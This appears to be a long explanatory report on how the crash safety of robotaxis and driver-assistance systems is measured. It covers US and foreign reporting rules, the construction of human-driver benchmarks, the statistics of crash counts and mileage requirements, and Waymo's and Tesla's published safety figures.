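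IIHS wanted monthly mileage by location, a single up-to-date record for each crash, and a ban on redacting entire crash accounts. VDOT, Virginia's transport department, also asked for mileage, along with direct access for states. Consumer Reports wanted to close the gap that let Ford learn of a fatal crash from social media. It proposed that companies with the technical means to monitor their cars be required to find and report crashes.

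The carmakers' alliance asked NHTSA to drop Level 2 reporting altogether and rely on its existing powers to investigate defects. It argued that NHTSA's estimate of two hours per report leaves out the work of deciding what to report, because companies must review every crash they hear about. Its members sent the agency an average of about 18,000 injury, death and damage claims a year between 2018 and 2022 under a separate program. Partial automation was available in roughly half of new 2025 models, so more of those claims will need checking.

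The alliance is right that screening takes work, but the total is small. NHTSA's 19,208 hours equal the work of about ten full-time employees across the industry. If companies also spent an hour screening each of 18,000 claims, that would add nine more. Dropping Level 2 would also remove reports that, according to NHTSA, have contributed to numerous investigations.

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal made the most extensive requests, in a June 2026 letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) published after NHTSA had rejected most of the changes. They want companies to disclose miles, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, and to report traffic violations, sudden stops and interference with emergency vehicles. They also want companies to disclose the data and methods behind any public safety claim. They argue that NHTSA can't say comparison falls outside the order's purpose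 while companies use crash statistics to sell cars. The senators also ask why NHTSA accepts Tesla's redactions, although the court ruling in April makes it harder to get the written accounts released.

The case for reporting mileage is strongest for robotaxis. Operators know how far each of their cars has driven, so they could easily report a monthly total for each city, which would let researchers calculate crash rates for every company. For Level 2 systems, the useful number is miles driven with the system on, which some carmakers can't measure. Total mileage is easier to collect. MITRE (2025), the mileage study of automatic braking, pooled readings that carmakers had collected remotely or during dealer visits.

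### California, Europe, Britain and China

California has long required more reporting than the federal government. Its Department of Motor Vehicles requires companies that test automated vehicles to report any collision causing damage, injury or death within 10 days, with no dollar threshold, and it publishes the reports. Test permit holders have also had to report their annual mileage and their disengagements, meaning the times when the system gave up control or the test driver took it. Disengagements are a poor safety measure because companies count them differently and can lower their numbers by testing on easy roads. In 2025 the department proposed replacing them with reports on system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking. The state's Public Utilities Commission separately collects trip and mileage data from robotaxi services. NHTSA wants uniform federal requirements to replace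 this kind of state reporting. That would be a loss to researchers unless the federal requirements included mileage.

For partial automation, European countries apply a United Nations regulation. It requires a manufacturer to notify the authority that approved the car as soon as practical after learning of a safety-critical event, if the system was on at the time or in the previous five seconds. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes this regulation in support of its five-second window. For fully automated vehicles, a 2022 EU regulation requires reports of serious events within a month and regular reports on the vehicles in service. These reports go to the authorities, and the EU has no public file of individual crashes like the American one.

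Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor how automated vehicles perform and publish its findings, and makes it a crime for companies to withhold certain safety information. The main parts of the Act are due to take effect in 2027. British comparisons will have to rely on injuries, because the national police statistics leave out crashes that only damage property.

China's 2021 national rules for road testing require companies to tell local authorities within 24 hours about any crash that kills or seriously injures someone or wrecks a vehicle. The authorities don't publish a national crash file, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for Chinese robotaxi fleets as they can for Waymo's.

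## Which human drivers should an automated vehicle be compared with?

A fair comparison uses human drivers in the same places, on the same kinds of road and in the same kind of vehicle, and counts the same kind of crash. Most studies include all such drivers, even those who are drunk, tired or distracted. That is the right group for judging whether robotaxis reduce crashes overall. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and their own careful driving needs a comparison with careful drivers, but almost no data exist for one.

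### Building a benchmark from public records

Scanlon and colleagues built benchmarks for three counties where robotaxis were carrying passengers: San Francisco, Los Angeles and Maricopa, which includes Phoenix. They started with all police-reported crashes in 2022, then narrowed the crashes and the miles driven together. These are the steps for San Francisco.

| What remains | Crashed vehicles | Million miles | Crashed vehicles per million miles |
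|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles, all roads | 9,482 | 2,239 | 4.24 |
| Passenger vehicles only | 8,492 | 1,932 | 4.39 |
| Surface streets only | 5,049 | 862 | 5.86 |
| Injury crashes only | 3,426 | 862 | 3.98 |
| Injury crashes, corrected for underreporting | 5,015 | 862 | 5.82 |

The human benchmark first excludes trucks, buses and motorcycles because robotaxis are ordinary cars. It then excludes freeways and other state highways because robotaxis at the time carried passengers only on surface streets. The excluded roads had only about 3.2 crashed vehicles per million miles, so including them would have made human drivers look safer than they are on the streets where robotaxis drive.

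The crashes and miles used to calculate a human crash rate must cover the same roads and vehicles. Scanlon and colleagues point out that a 2017 study by Teoh and Kidd counted human crashes on all roads but miles only on city-maintained ones, which inflates the human rate. The same study counted miles driven by all vehicles but only passenger-vehicle crashes, which lowers it. California's mileage data don't separate cars from trucks, so Scanlon and colleagues applied a federal estimate of the share of miles that cars drive.

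Location affects the comparison even more than road type. The uncorrected injury crash rate on San Francisco's surface streets is more than three times the national rate of 1.21 per million miles. A robotaxi there with 2 injury crashes per million miles would have a rate 65% higher than the national average but about 50% lower than that of the human drivers around it.

Crash outcomes must also be defined the same way for automated vehicles and human drivers. Police databases list only vehicles that made contact in a crash and were not parked, so Waymo leaves out crashes in which its car was not touched or was legally parked. For serious injuries, the company requests the police report, so that an officer rates the severity in both sets of data. It stopped comparing minor damage after the federal reporting order changed in 2025. Waymo (2025) explains that companies now report small collisions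 mainly when the robotaxi hit something, and no human crash data follow that rule.

California doesn't require police to send the state their reports of damage-only crashes. These make up 72% of police-reported crashes on Maricopa's surface streets but only 33% on San Francisco's, which suggests that many San Francisco reports are missing. The city's police-reported rate of 5.86 for human drivers is therefore probably too low, and injury crashes are a more reliable basis for comparison.

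The human data are also old. Waymo's September 2025 release compared crashes up to June 2025 with human rates from 2022. US road deaths have fallen by about 14% since then, so a 2022 benchmark may now overstate how often people crash. The error will vary by city, since crash rates in San Francisco and Los Angeles moved in opposite directions after 2020.

### Correcting for injuries that nobody reported

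The last row of the table allows for the 32% of injury crashes that, by NHTSA's estimate, never enter police records. The correction divides the recorded rate by 1 − 0.32:

3.98 / 0.68 = 5.85

Dividing the police-recorded figure of 3.98 by 0.68 (multiplying it by 1.47) corrects for the estimated 32% of crashes that police don't record, and gives 5.85. Adding 32% would give only 5.25, which is too low because the 32% is a share of all crashes, not of recorded ones. Scanlon and colleagues publish 5.82 because they use the unrounded 31.9% and don't correct fatal crashes, which they assume police always record.

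This correction favours the robotaxi because it raises the human crash rate but not the robotaxi's. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles across its five cities, 82% below the corrected human benchmark of 3.77. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74%. Scanlon and colleagues recommend publishing both versions, since the true value probably lies near or between them.

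The 32% is a national estimate, and cities differ. If San Francisco's police missed 20% of injury crashes, the true rate would be about 5.0, and if they missed 45% it would be about 7.2. Some evidence suggests they miss many. NHTSA's economists estimate that only 6% of serious injuries go unreported nationally, but when San Francisco's health department compared hospital records with police files, it found no police report for 39% of severely injured vehicle occupants, 28% of pedestrians and 33% of cyclists. The department defined "severe" broadly, to include any visit to a trauma centre. Waymo doesn't correct its benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so those comparisons may understate its advantage.

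### Adjusting for where in the city the cars drive

A county average treats all its streets as equally dangerous. Robotaxis go where passengers want to go, often to busy commercial districts where people crash more. Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, proposed a way to allow for this. They divide the county into small areas, calculate the human crash rate in each, and average those rates, weighting each area by the robotaxi fleet's share of miles there:

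Adjusted benchmark = (m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …)

Here m₁ is the number of miles the fleet drove in the first area, r₁ is the human crashed-vehicle rate in that area, and so on. The result is the crashed-vehicle rate human drivers would have had if they had spread their driving over the county as the fleet did. Suppose a city has just two districts.

| District | Human miles | Human crashed vehicles | Human rate per million miles | Robotaxi miles |
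|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown | 20 million | 160 | 8 | 7 million |
| Suburbs | 80 million | 240 | 3 | 3 million |
| Whole city | 100 million | 400 | 4 | 10 million |

The adjusted benchmark is (7 × 8 + 3 × 3) / 10, or 6.5 crashes per million miles. If the robotaxis had 40 crashes in their 10 million miles, their rate of 4 would equal the city average but be 38% below the rate of people driving in the same districts. The adjustment can also lower the benchmark. If the fleet had driven 9 million miles in the suburbs and 1 million downtown, the benchmark would be 3.5, and the same 40 crashes would put the robotaxis' rate 14% above it.

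Chen and colleagues applied the method to 21.9 million driverless Waymo miles, using areas of about half a square mile. The human rate of police-reported crashes rose from 5.86 to 8.08 in San Francisco, a factor of 1.38. The factor was 1.14 in Phoenix and 1.21 in Los Angeles. For serious injuries, the factor was 1.47 in San Francisco but 0.99 in Los Angeles, where the adjustment barely changed the rate.

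The factor changes as a service grows. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, and the factor was then below 1. It rose as the cars moved into the crowded northeast of the city. In Arizona, Waymo's older fleet operated only in the suburb of Chandler and had a factor of 1.01. If a company kept a high factor from an earlier period after moving to quieter streets, its safety record would look better than it is.

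All five authors work for Waymo, and the adjustment mostly helps their employer. But the crash and traffic data are public, and Waymo has published its own miles by area since October 2024, so outsiders can repeat the calculation. The adjustment also matters less when the fleet's crash rate is already far below the human rate. With San Francisco's factor of 1.38, a fleet that matched the unadjusted human rate would be 28% below the adjusted rate, while a fleet 80% below the unadjusted rate would be 86% below the adjusted one.

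### What the location adjustment leaves out

The traffic counts that Chen and colleagues used are annual averages, so they don't show what time of day people drive. Waymo did 40.5% of its San Francisco miles between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24.1% for all vehicles, and the police-reported crash rate at those hours was 1.25 times the average. Using separate 2016 data for the city, Chen and colleagues found that matching the time of day alone would raise the human rate by 5% for injury crashes and 16% for airbag crashes. It would lower the fatal-crash rate by 2%, though with a wide margin of error. They couldn't combine the two adjustments, and multiplying them would be wrong if the busiest districts are also the ones where people drive at night.

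Newer mileage data may solve this. *Do time of day and day of week matter*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, added a source that breaks miles down by hour and day. Waymo (2026) describes a comparison that matches place, day and hour together over 127 million miles. It found 359 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. More than half of that reduction, 189 crashes, came between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m., when drunk and tired drivers are most common, though Waymo also drives a lot at those hours.

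The adjustment also doesn't account for weather. Waymo's cars stop operating in heavy fog, heavy rain or blowing sand, but the benchmark includes human crashes in those conditions. Nobody counts human miles by weather, so researchers can't properly remove bad-weather driving from the benchmark. Chen and colleagues say that Waymo's cars encounter such weather fairly rarely, but that the data are too limited to show how weather affects the adjusted benchmark. The mismatch would be larger for a service in a snowy city that suspended operations during storms.

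Trip type is harder to adjust for. A robotaxi spends much of its time pulling over to pick up and drop off passengers, and it drives empty between rides. An ordinary driver may cross the same area on a familiar commute. Even within half a square mile, the two may use different streets, and the road-level traffic data leave out most small local streets.

Researchers are extending the benchmarks to new kinds of driving. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues added freeways in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* and found 2.4 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles in Atlanta but 0.7 in Phoenix. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues calculated fatal crash rates for the 50 largest US urban areas in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment*. Waymo employees wrote both papers. Feng Guo, a statistician at Virginia Tech, supports the general approach, arguing in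 *Autonomous Vehicle International* that safety assessments must move past "abstract, aggregated national averages".

### Four possible reference drivers

Once the places and roads match, researchers still have to decide which people to count. Each choice answers a different question.

| Human drivers | Question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone driving in the area | Are there fewer crashes than if people drove these miles as they do now? | Combines careful drivers with reckless ones |
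| Sober, attentive drivers | Does the system drive as well as a person who is driving properly? | Nobody records their miles |
| Drivers of new cars | Does it beat a person whose car has modern crash avoidance features? | Relies on private insurance data |
| Professional ride-hail drivers | Does a robotaxi crash less than the human taxi it replaces? | Few data, mostly on minor contacts |

In its published safety figures, Waymo compares its vehicles with all human drivers in the area, because it wants to measure the change from the status quo. Studies of automatic braking and stability control have usually measured the same kind of change.

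Drivers of new cars are a stricter benchmark, since most new cars can brake automatically and many older cars can't. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison by Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re, based on insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than all drivers, and 86% and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars. The stricter benchmark barely changes Waymo's result, though the figures imply that the newest cars have roughly 14% fewer property damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car. Some of that difference may come from the people who buy new cars.

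For a taxi company, the natural comparison is with people who drive passengers for a living, since they work on the same streets at similar hours and also stop constantly at the curb. The best-known attempt came from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, with support from General Motors and its robotaxi company, Cruise. UMTRI's summary, *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), gives two reasons for collecting new data. National crash records show what kind of road a crash happened on, but mileage records lack that detail, and the crash records cover only crashes reported to the police.

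The researchers followed ride-hail drivers in San Francisco for 5.6 million miles between 2016 and 2018. According to RCR Wireless, the study covered the whole city except for some roads with speed limits above 35 mph. They identified crashes by combining vehicle recordings with insurance information, and calculated a rate of 64.9 crashes per million miles. Cruise adopted this rate as the main benchmark for its driverless cars.

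That rate is eleven times the police-reported rate for San Francisco and far above the 10.5 to 17.6 per million miles that Scanlon and colleagues estimate for all contacts there, reported or not. Ride-hail drivers may crash more than others, but a more likely reason for much of the gap is that the vehicles recorded bumps too small for most drivers to report. Scanlon and colleagues object that the study doesn't make clear what the smallest contact it counted was. A robotaxi with 20 contacts per million miles would have 69% fewer than the ride-hail drivers, but 14% to 90% more than Scanlon and colleagues estimate for human drivers in the same city. We can't tell which comparison is right without knowing which contacts the robotaxi company counted.

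The study is also too small to draw conclusions about serious crashes. At San Francisco's average rate, 5.6 million miles of driving would include only about ten crashes with an airbag deployment and fewer than two with a serious injury or death.

Another approach uses the crash reports that ride-hail companies must file with California's Public Utilities Commission. J. J. Chen and S. E. Shladover used these reports in 2024 to compare Uber drivers with driverless Waymo and Cruise cars. They warned that the human drivers probably reported a smaller share of their crashes than the robotaxi companies did. Waymo says that no public source has both miles and crashes of every severity for taxi or ride-hail drivers.

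### Why careful drivers' miles are hard to count

Calculating a crash rate for sober drivers requires the number of sober drivers who crashed and the number of miles sober people drove. Police reports give a rough idea of how many crashed, but there is no data on the miles, because traffic counts don't show who was driving.

Missing data on how many miles drunk people drive may have little effect on the estimated crash rate for sober drivers. Suppose a city has 1,000 crashed vehicles in 200 million miles, or 5 per million miles, and police recorded 100 of the drivers as drunk. If drunk people drove 0.1% of the miles, the sober rate is 900 / 199.8, or 4.5 per million. If they drove 2%, it is 900 / 196, or 4.6. The count of 100 drunk drivers is a larger source of uncertainty, because police don't test everyone, especially after minor crashes. The sober rate should still include sober drivers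 hit by drunk drivers, because drunk drivers hit robotaxis too.

Attention is a much bigger problem because people are distracted for a large and unknown share of their driving. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 drivers were distracted. If people are distracted for 10% of their miles, the attentive rate is 700 / 180, or 3.9 per million. If they are distracted for 40%, it is 700 / 120, or 5.8, which would mean that attentive drivers crash more often than average. Police counts of distracted drivers are also unreliable, since few drivers admit to looking at a phone. The same person may be attentive at one intersection and distracted at the next, so researchers can't simply pick out a group of attentive drivers and follow them.

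Cameras inside cars can measure attention directly. The largest American study using them recorded about 34 million miles of driving. Noah Goodall has used such recordings to estimate crash rates for a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. But at the national rate, 34 million miles would include only about four crashes with a serious injury or death. Waymo has instead simulated how an attentive driver would respond in specific dangerous situations. This method doesn't require many miles of recorded driving, but it doesn't give a crash rate.

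### The RAVE checklist

With so many benchmarks to choose from, a company could pick the one that makes it look best. The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist is meant to set common rules. It came from a working group that first met in Washington in January 2024, and it has 15 recommendations on the quality of the comparison, the openness of the study and the interpretation of the results. These are split into 43 specific items, about two thirds of which the group marked as required where they apply and the data allow.

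Researchers must account for differences in how crashes are reported for automated vehicles and human drivers, use the same units for both, and test whether chance could explain the result. They must name their data sources and dates, say where the vehicles drove and whether a human supervisor was present, and describe the method in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. Finally, they must ask a specific question and draw only conclusions that follow from it.

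Scanlon and colleagues advise researchers who can't remove a bias to show how much the result depends on the doubtful choice, or to err on the side of making the automated vehicle look worse. One Waymo study took the second approach by counting a crash as police-reported whenever the company's form said that police were investigating or listed this as unknown. Its estimate of the safety benefit can therefore be read as a minimum.

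The checklist only recommends matching the places, hours and weather in which the two groups drove, although San Francisco's location factor shows that this can change a crash rate by more than a third. It sets no passing score, and no outside body checks studies against it, so Waymo assessed its own research. The checklist's authors include employees of Waymo, Cruise and the truck developer Torc Robotics, alongside insurers and academics. They describe the list as a foundation and don't intend it as a minimum standard.

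Waymo says the RAVE checklist is being developed into an international standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is working on a document with the same purpose, *Road vehicles — Retrospective safety performance assessment for Automated Driving Systems*, although its public summary doesn't mention RAVE. The work began in January 2026, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, and the text is still a working draft. It will recommend practices for studying crashes after deployment. It excludes near misses, simulation and ethical questions, so it is unlikely to say how much safer than people an automated vehicle should be.

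### The case for a stricter benchmark

The RAVE checklist leaves the choice of human driver to the researcher. Some critics think the average driver is too low a bar. M. A. Nees examined the problem in the 2019 paper *Safer than the Average Human Driver (who is Less Safe than Me)?* Someone who never drives drunk gains little from a car that is slightly safer than the average of a group that includes drunk drivers.

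This objection has a statistical basis, because a few reckless drivers can raise the average above everyone else's crash rate. Suppose reckless drivers do 5% of a city's miles and crash 20 times per million miles, while everyone else crashes 3 times per million. The average is 3.85. A robotaxi with a rate of 3.5 crashes 9% less often than the average but 17% more often than the careful majority. The service would add crashes if its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves carefully, but it would prevent a lot of crashes if many of them would otherwise have driven home drunk. Comparing robotaxis with the average gives their exact effect only if they replace a typical mix of driving, and none of the benchmarks measure what they replace.

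Scanlon and colleagues, in the benchmark study, accept that an ideal driver may "more closely match societal expectations for driving competency". They defend comparison with the average driver because only that measures the effect on the crashes that happen now. Both arguments are sound, and if the reduction is large enough, the fleet is safer than either kind of driver. If careful drivers crash half as often as the average driver, a fleet with 80% fewer crashes than average still has 60% fewer than careful drivers, but a fleet with 20% fewer than average has 60% more than careful drivers.

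## How many miles are needed before a difference in crash rates can be trusted?

The number of miles needed depends on how rare the crashes are and how big the difference is. If a robotaxi fleet has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, a few million miles are enough to show the difference. Fatal crashes are so rare that even a fleet with none would need well over 100 million miles to show any improvement, and a fleet with 20% fewer would need billions. Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles are enough to establish a large reduction in serious-injury crashes, but not yet a reduction in fatal ones.

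### How much of a crash count is luck

Crash counts vary even when the driving stays the same. The usual model of this variation is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that crashes happen independently and at a constant average rate per mile. If that rate implies μ crashes over some distance, the probability of exactly k crashes is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μ^k / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k (0! is 1). A fleet expected to average 5 crashes will have 2 or fewer about 12% of the time and 8 or more about 13% of the time.

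A confidence interval works backward from the observed count to the averages that could plausibly have produced it. Suppose a fleet has had three crashes. If its true average were 8.77, it would have three or fewer only 2.5% of the time, so 8.77 is the upper limit. If its true average were 0.62, it would have three or more only 2.5% of the time, so 0.62 is the lower limit. Dividing both limits by the miles driven gives the 95% interval for the crash rate.

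For a ratio of two rates, a good approximation is to divide and multiply the ratio by

e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

where a and b are the two crash counts, provided neither is very small. For the 64 Waymo crashes and 900,509 human crash involvements that Teoh and colleagues compared, the square root is 0.125 and the whole factor is 1.28, which gives their published interval around the ratio of 0.32. The human count adds almost nothing to the uncertainty, because 1/900,509 is tiny next to 1/64.

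### The RAND calculation

The best-known estimate of the miles needed to show a reduction in deaths comes from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, began with a fleet that has killed nobody. If its true rate is λ deaths per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e^(−λn), which is the Poisson formula with k = 0. Human drivers in 2013 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, the fleet must drive so far that a rate of 1.09 would produce no deaths only 5% of the time:

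e^(−λn) = 0.05

n = ln(20) / λ = 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

RAND's rate counts people killed, but a fleet's record counts its vehicles involved in fatal crashes. By the fleet's measure, the human rate off the interstates is about 1.8 per 100 million miles, and the distance needed falls to about 166 million miles. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, had earlier estimated 300 million miles at 99% confidence, according to *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020). RAND's rate would give 422 million miles at that confidence level, so Smith's figure implies a higher human rate of about 1.5 per 100 million.

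If the fleet has a single death, it must drive considerably farther, until the chance of one death or fewer at the human rate is only 5%.

| Deaths so far | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.74 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.30 | 578 million |
| 3 | 7.75 | 711 million |

### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

Suppose a fleet is truly 20% safer than human drivers, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. The gap between its deaths and the number expected of human drivers grows in proportion to the miles driven, but the random variation in its own count grows only with the square root of the miles, so the gap eventually stands out. After 5 billion miles, human drivers would be expected to cause 54 deaths and the fleet 43, a gap of 11. The random variation (the square root of 43) is about 6.6. The usual one-sided 95% test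 requires a gap of 1.645 times the random variation, which is also about 11, so the expected gap is just large enough to pass at 5 billion miles.

At 5 billion miles, the fleet therefore has only a 50% chance of passing the test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that an 80% chance would take 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the fleet is only 5% safer. Improvements in more common events take far fewer miles to show. Showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

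A large reduction in deaths also takes far fewer miles to detect. If a fleet had 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, about 580 million miles would give it a better than 80% chance of passing. Waymo drove about 17 million miles a month in the first half of 2026. At that pace, it would cover 580 million miles in under three years, but 11 billion would take more than 50.

### Can prior confidence replace miles?

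RAND's method uses only a car's miles and deaths. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) proposes a Bayesian method, which starts from engineers' existing confidence in the car and updates it as the miles accumulate. In one of its examples, 69 million miles without a death are enough to support a claim for which RAND's method requires 275 million.

A simplified version shows how confidence gained before road testing reduces the miles needed. Suppose engineers start with 90% confidence that their car has a tenth of the human fatality rate, and see a 10% chance that it has the same rate as human drivers. By Bayes' rule, 76 million miles without a death raise their confidence in the lower rate to 95%. If they had started at 50%, they would need 300 million miles without a death to reach 95%. If they had started at 90% but there was one death during testing, they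 would need 311 million.

The method thus needs fewer miles because it starts from an opinion about the car, and a regulator who doesn't share that opinion has no reason to accept the shorter distance. In a 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one of the researchers behind the method argues that it is more realistic than RAND's approach, because nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first, but accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove.

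### A worked example with Waymo's figures

Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its human benchmark predicts over 271.3 million miles, a reduction of 94.8%. These figures imply 3 crashes, against about 58 predicted, for a rate ratio of 0.05. The 95% Poisson limits for a count of 3 are 0.62 and 8.77. Dividing them by 58 gives a rate ratio between 0.01 and 0.15, which is a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

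This treats the human rate as exactly known. To allow for chance in the human count too, Waymo uses a method based on the binomial distribution, which estimates Waymo's share of all crashes in both groups. If Waymo had 3 crashes and human drivers had 58 over the same distance, Waymo's share would be 3 out of 61, with an interval from 1.0% to 13.7%. Converting those shares into rate ratios gives the first row below.

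| Waymo's crashes and miles | Human sample | Rate ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 271 million | 58 in 271 million | 0.05 | 0.010 to 0.159 |
| 3 in 271 million | Unlimited | 0.05 | 0.011 to 0.151 |
| 30 in 2.7 billion | Unlimited | 0.05 | 0.035 to 0.074 |

Increasing the human miles from 271 million to an unlimited number would barely narrow the interval, while ten times as many Waymo miles would shrink it by almost three quarters. Waymo ran a similar check on 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million of its miles, varying only the size of the human sample, and found that the interval hardly changed beyond 100 million human miles. It is therefore a mistake to dismiss the comparison because Waymo's miles are a tiny fraction of what Americans drive.

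The count of 3 may rise, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a federal report from Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026. A speeding SUV hit a stopped Waymo, and the SUV's driver was seriously hurt. Even if late reports doubled the count to 6, the interval would run only from 0.04 to 0.23. The interval would reach 1 only if Waymo had more than 40 such crashes. The benchmark could also be biased, but it would have to be more than six times too high to explain the gap.

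### Changing software and new cities

The Poisson model assumes a constant crash rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software and hardware. Waymo still pools all its driverless miles, because splitting them by version would leave most versions with too few crashes to analyse. IIHS and PARTS similarly pool data on automatic braking systems from several manufacturers.

Pooling miles across software releases can hide one that makes the driving worse. Suppose a new version drove the last 15 million of Waymo's miles and had twice the usual rate of injury crashes. It would have about 20 such crashes, compared with 10 for the old version. The pooled reduction would fall only from 82% to 81%, which would be easy to miss. Analysed alone, the new version would stand out, because a version that averaged 10 crashes over that distance would have 20 or more by chance less than 1% of the time.

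Serious injuries are too rare to give such a warning. If Waymo's current rate doubled, the expected number over 15 million miles would rise from 0.17 to 0.33, and there would be about a 72% chance of none occurring. Waymo says it relies on testing before release, rather than on its published crash rates, to judge whether a new version is safe.

A fleet that expands to new places has the same problem. Waymo (2026) announced that its reductions in airbag and injury crashes in Atlanta had become statistically significant after 5.4 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious-injury crashes on average. Waymo had none, but human drivers would also have had none about 30% of the time. Waymo's published comparison doesn't yet include newer cities such as Las Vegas and Miami Beach, where The Machine Record lists serious-injury crashes in July 2026.

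### Crashes that cluster and results checked repeatedly

Crashes can also cluster, because every car in a robotaxi fleet may have the same fault, while human drivers make mistakes separately. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that the Chinese service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly in Wuhan in April 2026. Its cars stopped across the city, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed.

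If crashes always came in pairs, 100 crashes would contain only 50 independent events, and the correct interval would be about 1.4 times as wide as the Poisson one. Rare faults that affect the whole fleet are harder to account for, because millions of uneventful miles on the same software are not millions of independent tests for them. A long good record is therefore weaker evidence against such faults than the interval suggests.

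Researchers who retest the data whenever new miles arrive are also more likely to find a difference that is only due to chance. With five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level, the chance of at least one such false alarm is about 14%. RAND's thresholds have the same problem. A fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers has a 5% chance of reaching 275 million miles without a death. If it keeps driving after a death and researchers test it against the later thresholds, its chance of passing at least one of the first three is about 9%.

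Waymo (2026) reported a 92% reduction in serious-injury crashes at 170 million miles and has since updated the figure at least twice. Repeated checking can't explain a result as extreme as 3 crashes against 58. Repeated checking is a bigger concern when a result has only just become significant, as could soon happen with deaths.

### What the record shows about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes of driverless Waymo cars up to the end of 2024. At least three have happened since.

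The following three fatal crashes, each involving a Waymo, all count towards a crashed-vehicle rate. In January 2025 a speeding Tesla hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a 27-year-old man died, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. NBC Bay Area described it as the first fatal crash involving a driverless car. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot. Understanding AI reports that the impact threw the rider into the path of another car. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026).

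The comparison excludes the Dallas crash, which happened after June 2026 and outside the areas it covers. That leaves two fatal crashes in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles in the places where Waymo operated. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance. The ratio of Waymo's two crashes to those six is 0.33, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.2. Using the national rate, which gives roughly five expected crashes, raises the upper limit to 1.5.

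The data therefore suggest fewer fatal crashes but don't establish it. They make it unlikely that Waymo's rate is far above the human one. At the local rate, with no third fatal crash, the whole interval would fall below 1 at about 330 million miles, a few months of driving after June. With a third crash, it would take about 400 million. Waymo plans to publish a comparison once calculations made in advance show that a significant result is possible. That is sound as long as the publication date depends on the miles driven and not on the number of deaths.

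If fatal crashes had fallen by 95%, as serious-injury crashes did, the expected number for Waymo would be about 0.3, and the chance of two or more would be about 4%. The actual reduction is probably smaller, but two fatal crashes are too few to estimate it.

Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road miles with simulation and other tests. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the human drivers with its software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Such simulations can test the software on crashes that people have already had, but they can't count new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

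## What do Tesla's figures show about Full Self-Driving (Supervised)?

Teslas have fewer serious crashes per mile with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on than when people drive them manually, but Tesla's figures don't establish that the system is the reason. Tesla's best-known claim, that cars using the system have seven to nine times fewer major collisions than the average US vehicle, compares two different kinds of crash. Tesla's better comparison, between its own cars on the same types of road, shows a reduction of about half. Drivers choose when to use the system, and their choices could account for some or all of that reduction.

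Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a partial automation (Level 2) system despite its name. It uses eight cameras to steer, brake, change lanes, stop at traffic lights and turn at intersections, on city streets and highways. As with any Level 2 system, its crash rate reflects the driver and the car together.

### How Tesla builds its four crash rates

Tesla released new North American figures in early 2026, and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) gives the underlying counts.

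| Group | Major collisions | Miles | Miles per major collision | Major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas with FSD on | 830 | 4.4 billion | 5.3 million | 0.19 |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | More than 16,000 | 35 billion | 2.2 million | 0.46 |
| Teslas driven manually, without those features | 250 | 214 million | 855,000 | 1.17 |
| US average | Nearly 5 million | 3.3 trillion | 660,000 | 1.5 |

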